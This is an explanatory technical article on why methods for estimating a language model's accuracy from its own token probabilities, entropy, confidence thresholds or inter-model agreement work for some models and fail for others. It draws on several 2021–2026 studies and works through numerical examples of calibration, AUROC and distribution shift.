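# Why a method for estimating a language model's accuracy can work for one model and fail for another

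## Accuracy estimates and the signals they are built from

An accuracy estimator predicts what share of the answers from a language model, called the target model, are correct without anyone grading those answers. It usually uses the probabilities that the target model computes as it writes. Typically, someone grades a modest number of answers, fits a statistical model that links the probabilities to the grades, and applies it to ungraded answers. The target model's operator usually wants one accuracy figure for each slice, which is a group of inputs such as a benchmark or a category of user request.

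The same procedure for estimating accuracy can work well for one model and badly for another. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) fitted one estimator in the same way to nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each answering real users' chat requests from 11 categories. They held out one category at a time, estimated the quality of the model's responses there, and compared the estimates with scores from a separate grading model. The correlation, which would be 1 if estimates and scores fell on a rising straight line, was 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and −0.22 for Ministral-3 3B, a Mistral model of similar size. With only 11 categories, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.68 to 0.98 for Phi and from −0.72 to 0.44 for Ministral. The Ministral result is therefore compatible with no relation, but the two intervals do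 not overlap, so the difference between the models needs an explanation.

### What grading costs

People want such estimates because grading costs money for every response. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, puts the price of a label at about 8.3 cents from a human and 0.1 cents from the model GPT-5.2. A layperson can judge those short comments, but grading that requires expertise costs far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist.

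Model graders are cheaper, but their cost grows with traffic. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) calculates a cost of about 1.4 cents per conversational turn, or about $14,000 for a million turns. The cost also depends heavily on the grader. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), grading a thousand questions cost $30 with Anthropic's Opus and 10 cents with a smaller Qwen model on the operator's own hardware. An operator has much less reason to look for a substitute if the small grader is good enough.

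A random sample of 400 graded answers is enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within about four percentage points. Grading becomes expensive when an operator wants a figure for each of 200 slices every week, which takes 80,000 grades a week, or roughly $6,600 at the TikTok study's human rate. The model's own probabilities come with the response at almost no extra cost.

### Next-token probabilities and entropy

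A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws the next token from this distribution, and the process repeats. A logprob is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies a restaurant review. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. These add up to about 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 belongs to tokens that are not listed. Interfaces that return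 logprobs generally include only the k most likely tokens, which is called top-k truncation.

Token entropy condenses the distribution at one step into a single number:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The logarithm is natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is then 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39 nats. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is about 1.09 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

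Truncation lowers the computed entropy, because the sum skips the tokens the interface leaves out. If the interface returned only two tokens of the first distribution, the computed entropy would be 0.24 instead of 0.39. With 20 tokens, the loss hardly mattered for Phi-3.5-mini, the one model on which Memoli Buffa and Del Corro checked it. When they recomputed its entropies from the full vocabulary on three mathematics benchmarks, the new values separated right answers from wrong ones almost exactly as well as the truncated ones had.

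Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, not whether its answer is true. Splitting probability between two synonyms raises the entropy without changing whether the answer is correct. Entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong, as when a model puts nearly all its probability on a false date. Any link between entropy and correctness is therefore empirical, and it can be strong in one model and weak in another.

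### From many tokens to one score

A response of 300 tokens has 300 entropies, but an estimator needs a summary of fixed size. The simplest summaries are the mean, the maximum and the sum. Quantiles describe the spread. For example, nine tenths of the token entropies fall below the 90% quantile.

Other summaries use only the logprobs of the tokens the model wrote and ignore the alternatives. The average negative log-likelihood is the mean of these logprobs over the response, with the sign reversed. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. It rises whenever the average does, so replacing one with the other never changes how responses are ranked.

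Two example responses show how length affects these signals. The first has four tokens, three chosen from the 0.9/0.05/0.05 distribution and one from the 0.4/0.3/0.3 distribution, and the model picks the most likely token each time. The second has 40 tokens and repeats this pattern ten times.

| Statistic | 4 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Median token entropy | 0.39 | 0.39 |
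| Maximum token entropy | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Sum of token entropy | 2.27 | 22.7 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.29 | 0.0000044 |

The sum grows tenfold and the probability of the whole response collapses, although the model was no less sure at any step. (In real text the maximum tends to creep up too, because a longer response has more steps at which a high value can occur.)

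Whether this sensitivity to length is a defect depends on the task. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) treats it as a bias and warns that dividing by length can introduce a new one. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing by length made the scores worse at identifying wrong solutions, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of errors. A summed statistic may therefore work largely because longer solutions are more often wrong. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, guard against this by including the token count as a baseline.

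An estimator can use more than one statistic. An entropy profile is a fixed set of statistics computed for every response. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use up to 17, including likelihood measures, and train a small classifier on graded answers to determine which ones matter.

### Flagging answers, ranking slices, estimating accuracy

An operator might use these scores to flag individual wrong answers for a person to check. This use depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get lower uncertainty scores than right ones. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B on the benchmark MATH, Memoli Buffa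 and Del Corro measured an AUROC of 0.91 for the summed negative log-likelihood and 0.41 for the average negative log-likelihood, using the same responses.

Estimating a slice's accuracy means putting a number on the whole group. The fitted classifier assigns each response x a probability P̂(x) of being correct, and the estimate for a slice D of n responses is the average:

Â(D) = (1/n) Σ P̂(x)

The usual test is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy across slices. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, so if the estimate for one slice is ten points too high and the estimate for another is ten points too low, the MAE for the two is ten points.

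An operator deciding where to intervene first needs only to know how the slices rank by accuracy. Suppose three slices have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the estimates are 50%, 60% and 70%. The order is right and the correlation is a perfect 1, but the MAE is 20 points. The 0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini is evidence about how slices compare with each other. It doesn't show whether the estimates were at the right level, because the researchers first subtracted from each estimate the average for the categories used in fitting.

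The level depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of the answers that a well-calibrated score puts at 0.8, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its share of the n answers:

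ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose eight of ten answers are right, and the right ones all get a confidence of 0.3 while the wrong ones get 0.1. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.26 against a true accuracy of 0.80, and the ECE is 0.58. If all ten answers get a confidence of 0.8 instead, the ECE falls to zero and the accuracy estimate is exact, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because identical scores can't help find the two wrong answers.

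A confidence score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or be better calibrated but rank them poorly. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Google's gemma-2-2b-it to predict whether its answers were right. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, but its ECE was 0.22 because it was systematically underconfident. Rescaling its output along a smooth curve fitted to graded answers cut the ECE to 0.006 and did not change the AUROC, since the rescaling preserves order. The confidence that the language model stated when prompted had an ECE of only 0.07 before any correction, but its AUROC was 0.57, which that kind of rescaling cannot improve.

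This was one model with 2 billion parameters, and it mostly answered questions about a supplied passage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation between the two properties across 80 models. ECE and AUROC were generally only weakly correlated, and almost uncorrelated when confidence was read from hedging words such as "probably".

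A weak detector of single errors can still give a good accuracy estimate for a slice, because the detector's errors on individual responses cancel in the average as long as they are not biased in one direction on that slice. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests on science and mathematics benchmarks, the AUROC on single answers explained less than a tenth of the variation in the error of slice-level estimates.

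### Text, logprobs and internal activations

An estimator can use only the signals that the target model's provider exposes. If the provider exposes only text, one can ask the model for a confidence figure, look for hedging words, compare several sampled answers to the same question, or train a classifier on questions and answers. Some users of Claude have only text to work with, since Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the parameters that request logprobs as ignored.

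The statistics described above require logprobs, and APIs differ in how many they return. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference allows requests for up to 20 alternatives per token, but notes that fewer may be returned and that parameter support varies among reasoning models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned logprobs, with between 5 and 20 per token. The number matters because entropy requires the alternatives' logprobs, while perplexity requires only the chosen token's. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.2 still returned the chosen token's logprob but gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives, which would have broken an entropy-based estimator but not a perplexity-based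 one.

Reading a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, generally requires running the model oneself. The common labels do not consistently separate methods that read activations from methods that read token probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues call both kinds "white-box", while Tao and colleagues include token probabilities among their "black-box" methods.

More access to the model can help, though the gain is uneven. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, the classifier on activations had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.80 for both the average logprob and classifiers that saw only text. On six datasets not used in training, the activation classifier had 0.82 and the other two methods had 0.73. The text classifiers needed about 75,000 graded answers for training to match the logprob score, which needed none. But the logprob score depended on which tokens were averaged.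 When the average covered the whole output, most of which was formatting and explanation, the AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.64.

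## When averaged confidence equals accuracy, and when it does not

Most of the estimators described so far depend on a curve g learned from graded answers. For a score such as mean token entropy or the output of a fitted classifier, g(s) is the share of graded answers with score s that were correct. To estimate accuracy on a new slice D, one looks up g(s) for every ungraded answer in D and averages the results.

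Let w(s) be the share of answers in D that have score s, and let r(s) be the share of those answers that are actually correct. The estimate and the true accuracy are

Â(D) = Σₛ w(s) g(s)

A(D) = Σₛ w(s) r(s)

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

Â(D) − A(D) = Σₛ w(s) [g(s) − r(s)]

Because w(s) appears in both sums, a change in the mix of scores causes no error by itself. If D has many more high-entropy answers than the graded data had, the estimate falls, as it should. All of the error comes from the gap between g(s) and r(s), which opens when the link between score and correctness changes. Having few graded answers also widens the gap, because g is then only a rough fit. The estimate is exact if the link is the same in D as in the graded data, or if g is too high at some scores and too low at others by amounts that cancel.

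The formula can't guarantee either condition, because r(s) depends on which model wrote the answers and which questions it was asked. The same code, fitted the same way, can therefore give a correct accuracy estimate for one model and a wrong one for another.

The simplest estimator does no fitting and treats the model's confidence as its probability of being right, so g(s) = s. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, note that average confidence then equals accuracy if the model is perfectly calibrated on the new data. An image classifier they examined was not perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy on both ordinary photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object.

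### Two models with the same estimate

Suppose that in the graded data, 90% of low-entropy answers and 30% of high-entropy answers are correct. If a new slice is half low-entropy and half high-entropy answers, its estimated accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Suppose also that two models, A and B, have this same graded record and this same mix of entropies on the new slice. Model A's accuracy at each entropy level is unchanged on the new slice, but Model B's falls to 60% for low-entropy answers and 20% for high-entropy answers.

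| | Share of new slice | Rate in graded data | Model A's rate in new slice | Model B's rate in new slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 50% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| High entropy | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The estimate is exact for Model A and 20 points too high for Model B. The operator sees the same entropies and the same estimate in both cases. (Chance adds a little error even for Model A. If the slice has only 100 answers, its accuracy will typically land within about four points of 60%.)

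An exact estimate doesn't prove that the link between entropy and accuracy held. If a model's rates on the new slice were 80% and 40%, the estimate would be ten points too high for low-entropy answers and ten too low for high-entropy ones. These errors would cancel, and the estimate would again match the overall accuracy of 60%. They can stop canceling when the mix of scores changes. On another slice with 80% low-entropy answers, the same model would score 72% against an estimate of 78%.

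If an operator only wants to rank slices by accuracy, a change in the link between confidence and accuracy doesn't affect the ranking as long as it shifts every estimate by the same amount. The ranking is wrong when the error differs enough between slices to reverse their order.

### Why the link moves

The link between entropy and accuracy can change even when the model does not, because answers with the same entropy can differ in accuracy. Suppose that some low-entropy answers are familiar facts, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and the rest involve popular misconceptions, which it gets right 15% of the time. If misconceptions make up one in 16 of the low-entropy answers in the graded data, accuracy on those answers is 90%. In a slice where they make up seven in 16, accuracy is 60%, as it was for Model B. Entropy cannot distinguish the two kinds of answers because it is equally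 low for both.

Some scores stay more reliable than others when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compared the average logprob of the answer with estimators trained to predict difficulty from the question. The average logprob did at least as well on familiar questions and much better after the mix of questions shifted. According to the paper, this is because the trained estimators learn which areas of the question space are easy, whereas signals from the generation process do not depend on the distribution of questions. This is a good reason to prefer logprobs to estimates based on the question's text. But the share of correct answers at a given score can still change even if the score is computed the same way, as in the misconceptions example.

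One version of the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used token probabilities to predict how often a model's repeated answers would agree. It had a low calibration error on data like its training data, but on different mathematics data it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. This suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement varies across datasets. The evidence about accuracy is indirect, because the method was fitted to agreement rather than correctness.

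### Why AUROC does not reveal the error

Model B's score still separates right answers from wrong ones. Of every 100 answers in the new slice, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. Entropy is low for 30 of the right answers and high for 40 of the wrong ones. A random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one with probability (40/60) × (30/40) = 0.50. The two have equal entropy with probability 0.42, and ties count half, so the AUROC is about 0.71. An operator could reasonably call the score a useful error detector, even though the accuracy estimate is off by 20 points.

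The accuracy estimate can be wrong without a drop in AUROC to warn of it. A model that got 70% of its low-entropy answers and 5% of its high-entropy answers right would have an AUROC of 0.85, higher than Model A's 0.81 on the same slice. Its accuracy would be 37.5%, so the 60% estimate would be even further off than for Model B. Measuring AUROC on the new slice also requires graded answers from that slice, which would give the accuracy directly.

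The estimate can also be exact when AUROC is poor. In the earlier example, all ten answers had a confidence of 0.8, so the AUROC was 0.5, but the estimate was exact. AUROC depends on how scores differ between right and wrong answers within the slice, whereas the estimate depends on how often answers with those scores are correct on average.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found a weak relation between AUROC and estimation error, which fits this account. AUROC explained 0.5% of the variation in error when they fitted the estimator on one very easy and one very hard benchmark, and 9.7% when they fitted it on two benchmarks of medium difficulty.

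Discrimination still matters. If a score were unrelated to correctness everywhere, g would be flat, and the estimate for every slice would be roughly the average accuracy of the graded data. That estimate would be exact only for slices that happened to have that accuracy. To track differences in accuracy between slices, the mix of scores has to change with accuracy, whether or not the scores separate right answers from wrong ones within each slice.

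### Counting answers above a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the fitted curve with a single confidence threshold. ATC sets the threshold on graded data so that the share of answers with confidence above it equals the accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on a new slice as the share of answers above the same threshold.

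Here are ten graded answers in order of confidence:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Seven of the ten answers are right, so the threshold must have seven answers above it. Any value between 0.62 and 0.70 works, such as 0.66. Another ten answers, which are ungraded, have confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.86, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.33. Five of these are above 0.66, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

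The threshold misclassifies two of the graded answers. The one at 0.88 is above it but wrong, and the one at 0.55 is below it but right. These two mistakes cancel in the count. In general, for a slice of n answers,

estimate − accuracy = (wrong answers above the threshold − right answers below it) / n

The method sets the threshold so that, in the graded data, the number of wrong answers above it equals the number of right answers below it. The two numbers may not be equal in the new slice, where five of the ten answers are above the threshold and the estimate is therefore 50%. If one of the five answers above the threshold is wrong and one of the five below is right, the true accuracy is also 50%. If three above are wrong and one below is right, the true accuracy is 30% and the estimate is 20 points too high.

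In the error formula, ATC sets g(s) to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Few models are always right above some confidence and always wrong below it, so the method relies on errors above the threshold cancelling errors below it. It can fail even when the link between confidence and accuracy has not changed. Suppose the graded answers are split evenly among five confidence bands with accuracies of 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%. Overall accuracy is 60%, so ATC places the threshold just below the third band. If every answer in a new slice belongs to the second band and the link holds, accuracy is 75%. Averaging the fitted rates gives the correct figure, but ATC gives 100% because every answer is above the threshold.

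That slice is contrived, and real slices usually have scores on both sides of the threshold. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests on language models, the best versions of ATC had a lower typical error than the fitted classifier.

ATC uses only the order of the scores. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the estimate unchanged, because the threshold moves with the scores. Perplexity and average negative log-likelihood therefore give identical ATC estimates, and a recalibration that only stretches or compresses the scores cannot correct an ATC estimate.

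The choice between entropy and the probability of the most likely option can still matter. Maaz and colleagues showed that the two measures always rank answers in the same order when there are two options. With three options, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 1.03 and 0.69 nats. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the two measures can give different estimates.

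Difference-of-confidence methods keep the size of the scores and assume that overconfidence stays constant. In the version that *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) writes out, one takes the accuracy on graded data and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

estimate = graded accuracy − (average confidence on graded data − average confidence on D)

Suppose a model has 70% accuracy and 85% average confidence on the graded data, and 75% average confidence on the new slice. Subtracting the 10-point drop in confidence from the 70% accuracy gives an estimate of 60%, whereas average confidence alone would give 75%. The estimate is too high if accuracy falls more than confidence. Guillory and colleagues also used artificially altered images to fit a regression that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. On several sets of naturally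 different images, the regression cut prediction error by almost half compared with other methods.

The size of such errors depends on both the data and the model. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on large collections of image classifiers. ATC was off by an average of 1.2 points on a re-collected version of a standard dataset and by 11.9 points on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Even when it worked for better classifiers, it was generally inaccurate for those that did badly on the new images, which are the ones an operator would want to be warned about.

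### What ungraded data cannot settle

Each of these methods assumes something about how the new slice differs from the graded data. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid making such an assumption. Without further assumptions, even unlimited graded data from the old distribution and unlimited ungraded inputs from the new one determine the accuracy of every possible classifier only if they also determine how probable each label is for each new input. If two different sets of label probabilities both fit the data, one can construct a classifier that is more accurate under one set than under the other, and the data are not enough to tell which accuracy is correct.

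Two common assumptions illustrate the result. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label does not.

Consider a model that answers "yes" to every long question and "no" to every short one. In the graded data, the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions. Of these, 90% are long, compared with 30% of the questions whose correct answer is "no", so the model is right 80% of the time. In a new slice, 78% of the questions are long. Under covariate shift, the correct answer is still "yes" for 75% of long questions and "no" for 87.5% of short ones, so accuracy is about 78%. Under label shift, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" has risen to 80%, and accuracy is 86%. The graded data, the ungraded questions and the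 model's outputs are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one.

The same problem arises for language models such as A and B. Their graded records and ungraded entropies match, so any procedure that uses only this information must give them the same estimate, which cannot be right for both because their accuracies differ. No amount of ungraded data can, by itself, show that an estimator is accurate for a new model. Its success on another model does not show this either, unless we assume that the two models have similar links between entropy and accuracy.

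Ungraded data can still show that an estimate is unreliable. If most scores in a slice lie outside the range seen in the graded data, g is a guess there. Finding most scores inside that range is less informative, because r(s) can change while the scores look normal. To check r(s), someone has to grade some of the target model's own answers on the new kind of input. Even a few such grades can also help correct the estimate.

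### Agreement between models

An operator can also run several models on the same inputs and measure how often their answers match. This requires no grades and provides information that one model's scores do not contain. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain that for disagreement to identify errors, a second model must agree with the target model where the target is right and disagree where it is wrong. They argue that the first condition usually holds approximately when both models learn from the same data, but the second often fails because the models make similar mistakes. The agreement rate then overestimates accuracy. To address this, they train a group of models to disagree with the target on suspect answers, which takes much more work than reading logprobs.

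Baek and colleagues use agreement less directly. They build on an earlier finding that, for many changes of dataset, different models' accuracies on the old and new data lie close to a straight line after applying the probit transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks usually follow nearly the same one. They call this agreement-on-the-line.

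To use the pattern, one runs at least three models on both datasets and computes the agreement rate of every pair on each. Fitting a line to the transformed rates gives a slope a and an intercept b, with no grades from the new data. The simplest version of the estimate applies that line to a model's accuracy on the graded data:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(graded accuracy) + b

With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3, a model that is 80% accurate on the graded data has an estimated accuracy of about 68% on the new data.

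How closely the agreement rates fit a line is also a useful but inconclusive check on the method. A refined version of the method had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight image datasets where agreement followed a line closely, and about 5 points on two where it did not. The 3.9-point error came from CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected image dataset on which the agreement rates lay almost perfectly on a line, but that line was steeper than the one for accuracy. Garg and colleagues' result still applies, because the method assumes that the two lines match, and no one can confirm that from ungraded data.

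The lines can match only if agreement falls when accuracy does, which requires the models to make sufficiently different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on about 41% of the questions. If they instead answer the same 60% correctly and pick the same wrong option on 87% of the rest, they agree on about 95%.

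The 87% figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). It is the average rate at which models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across two large collections of models, with more agreement among more accurate models. The method may therefore work less well as models improve.

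Fine-tuning can restore enough diversity among copies of a model for the method to work. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fine-tuned many copies of small language models on question answering and text classification. Copies that started from different random values in their final layer followed the agreement-on-the-line pattern. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of training examples agreed too much on new data. On a shift from Wikipedia passages to Reddit posts, the estimates' average error relative to the true score was 3.5% with different starting values, 9.6% with different orderings and 13.9% with different selections.

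Combining fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters from several families also produced accurate estimates. Without fine-tuning, however, agreement did not reliably predict accuracy. This seriously limits the method for operators who only prompt general-purpose models, and it also multiplies the cost of running them.

Sampling several answers from one model requires no other models, but the samples can share the model's misconceptions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested two models and found that agreement among repeated answers was a poor substitute for stated confidence, because independent attempts often repeated the same error. Averaging the two measures with fixed weights did not transfer reliably from one model to the other.

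## How much depends on the model, the method and the task

Testing one estimator on several models can show that its results vary, but not whether another estimator would have been steadier or whether changing the questions would have mattered more than changing the model. To separate these influences, researchers have to test several estimators on each of several models and tasks. The studies that do this mostly measure AUROC on individual answers, so they evaluate the signal an estimator starts from and only indirectly the accuracy estimate it produces.

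### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 uncertainty scores for three open-weight models, Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B, on four tasks that define an error differently. In RAGTruth, the model works from a supplied text, and human annotators mark whatever the text does not support, even if it is true. In PreciseWikiQA, the model answers short factual questions. In LongWiki, it writes long factual answers, and a grading model checks their claims against Wikipedia. In NonExistentRefusal, it is asked about invented things, and a response counts as an error if the model answers as though they exist. The researchers ranked the scores by AUROC for each of the 12 combinations of task and model.

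They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of scores, one checks whether both rankings put the same score ahead. Then

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of four scores differ only in the order of the top two, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.67.

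When the model stayed the same and the task changed, tau averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. The two rankings then agree on about 55% of pairs, little better than chance, so a ranking from one task is almost no guide to another. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, tau was 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. A ranking from one model is therefore a fair guide to another on the first two tasks, but gets about a third of the pairs wrong on the other two.

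On RAGTruth, a different score worked best for each of the three models. The table gives the AUROC of some simple scores. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole response, and a less probable response counts as more uncertain.

| Score on RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
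| Mean token entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Response length | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For Mistral 7B, sequence probability tied for best with a more elaborate score built on token probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, a score that uses the model's attention weights did best, at 0.65. For Llama-2 13B, counting the tokens in the response worked better than any estimator.

Response length explains part of this. Among Llama-2 13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Agnimo and colleagues therefore repeated the test within groups of responses of similar length. Sequence probability still had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group for Mistral 7B, but it fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. The 0.63 for Llama-2 13B therefore seems to have come largely from length, while Mistral's probabilities provided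 information beyond length.

The study's comparison with AlignScore, a separate model that checks a response against a reference text, is evidence against another possible explanation, that the Llama models' errors were harder to spot. AlignScore's AUROC on RAGTruth averaged 0.71 over the three models with a standard deviation of 0.02, while sequence probability averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A checker with a reference could detect the three models' errors about equally well, but the models differed in how well their own probabilities reflected those errors.

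For some models, an uncertainty score can even tend to be higher on correct responses than on errors. On NonExistentRefusal, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 for Mistral 7B, 0.51 for Llama-2 7B and 0.26 for Llama-2 13B. Llama-2 13B's correct refusals tended to have higher entropy than its errors, so an operator who flagged its high-entropy responses would generally have caught fewer errors than by flagging the same number at random. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on the same responses. Length is probably responsible here too, since the token count alone had an AUROC of 0.87. Responses that accepted the false premise were longer than refusals, and a long, fluent invention can have a low average entropy but a tiny total probability.

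Agreement between rankings also doesn't measure how good the scores are. If every score lost 0.15 of AUROC on a new model, tau would still be 1. On PreciseWikiQA, where the rankings agreed fairly well, the AUROC of mean token entropy fell from 0.72 for Mistral 7B to 0.55 for Llama-2 13B. An operator who used the same score on the second model could have made a reasonable choice and still had a score that performed close to chance.

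The AUROCs may not hold for current models, because the models tested date from 2023 and did badly on the tasks. Each got between 7% and 14% of the graded PreciseWikiQA answers right, and Llama-2 7B rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 cases. The models had to be ones whose RAGTruth responses people had already annotated, which ruled out newer ones.

The design also makes tasks more likely to appear the most important factor, because the tasks vary more than the models do. The tasks range from refusing a trick question to summarizing a document, whereas the models are all small and two belong to one family. A study that tested models of very different sizes and training on similar quiz questions could have found that the model matters more than the task.

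### Does sampling several answers give a steadier score?

Semantic entropy is a common alternative to scores based on a single response. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. In the version that Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, set out, two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

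SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Eight answers name Canberra in various wordings, one names Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. Differences in wording don't add to it, which removes one weakness of token entropy. But if all ten answers named Sydney, the semantic entropy would be zero and the method would miss the error. The method also requires ten extra generations per question.

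*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from 11 specialties and found that semantic entropy was the most consistent score. The models wrote a full answer and marked one of four options. Testoni and Calixto sampled ten responses per question, shuffled the options each time, and computed the entropy of the chosen options. This score worked well for nearly all the models, including the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, but less well for Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. Most methods that need only one response ranked answers poorly and were poorly calibrated. Larger models generally gave more reliable confidence estimates when asked.

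Part of this advantage may come from the setup, because semantic entropy used only the chosen option, while the probability-based scores covered the whole written answer, including the explanation. Alves and Vermeersch's average logprob was also much less useful when it covered the whole output. A probability score for the option letter alone might have been steadier than the ones in this comparison.

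Scores that ranked answers well were not always well calibrated. Llama-3.2-3B's semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of any model, significantly above the runner-up, but was among the worst calibrated. More accurate models were not always better calibrated either. On pediatrics questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, yet Llama-3.1-70B's scores were better calibrated. An operator who used these scores directly as probabilities would get different errors from different models, even where the scores ranked answers well.

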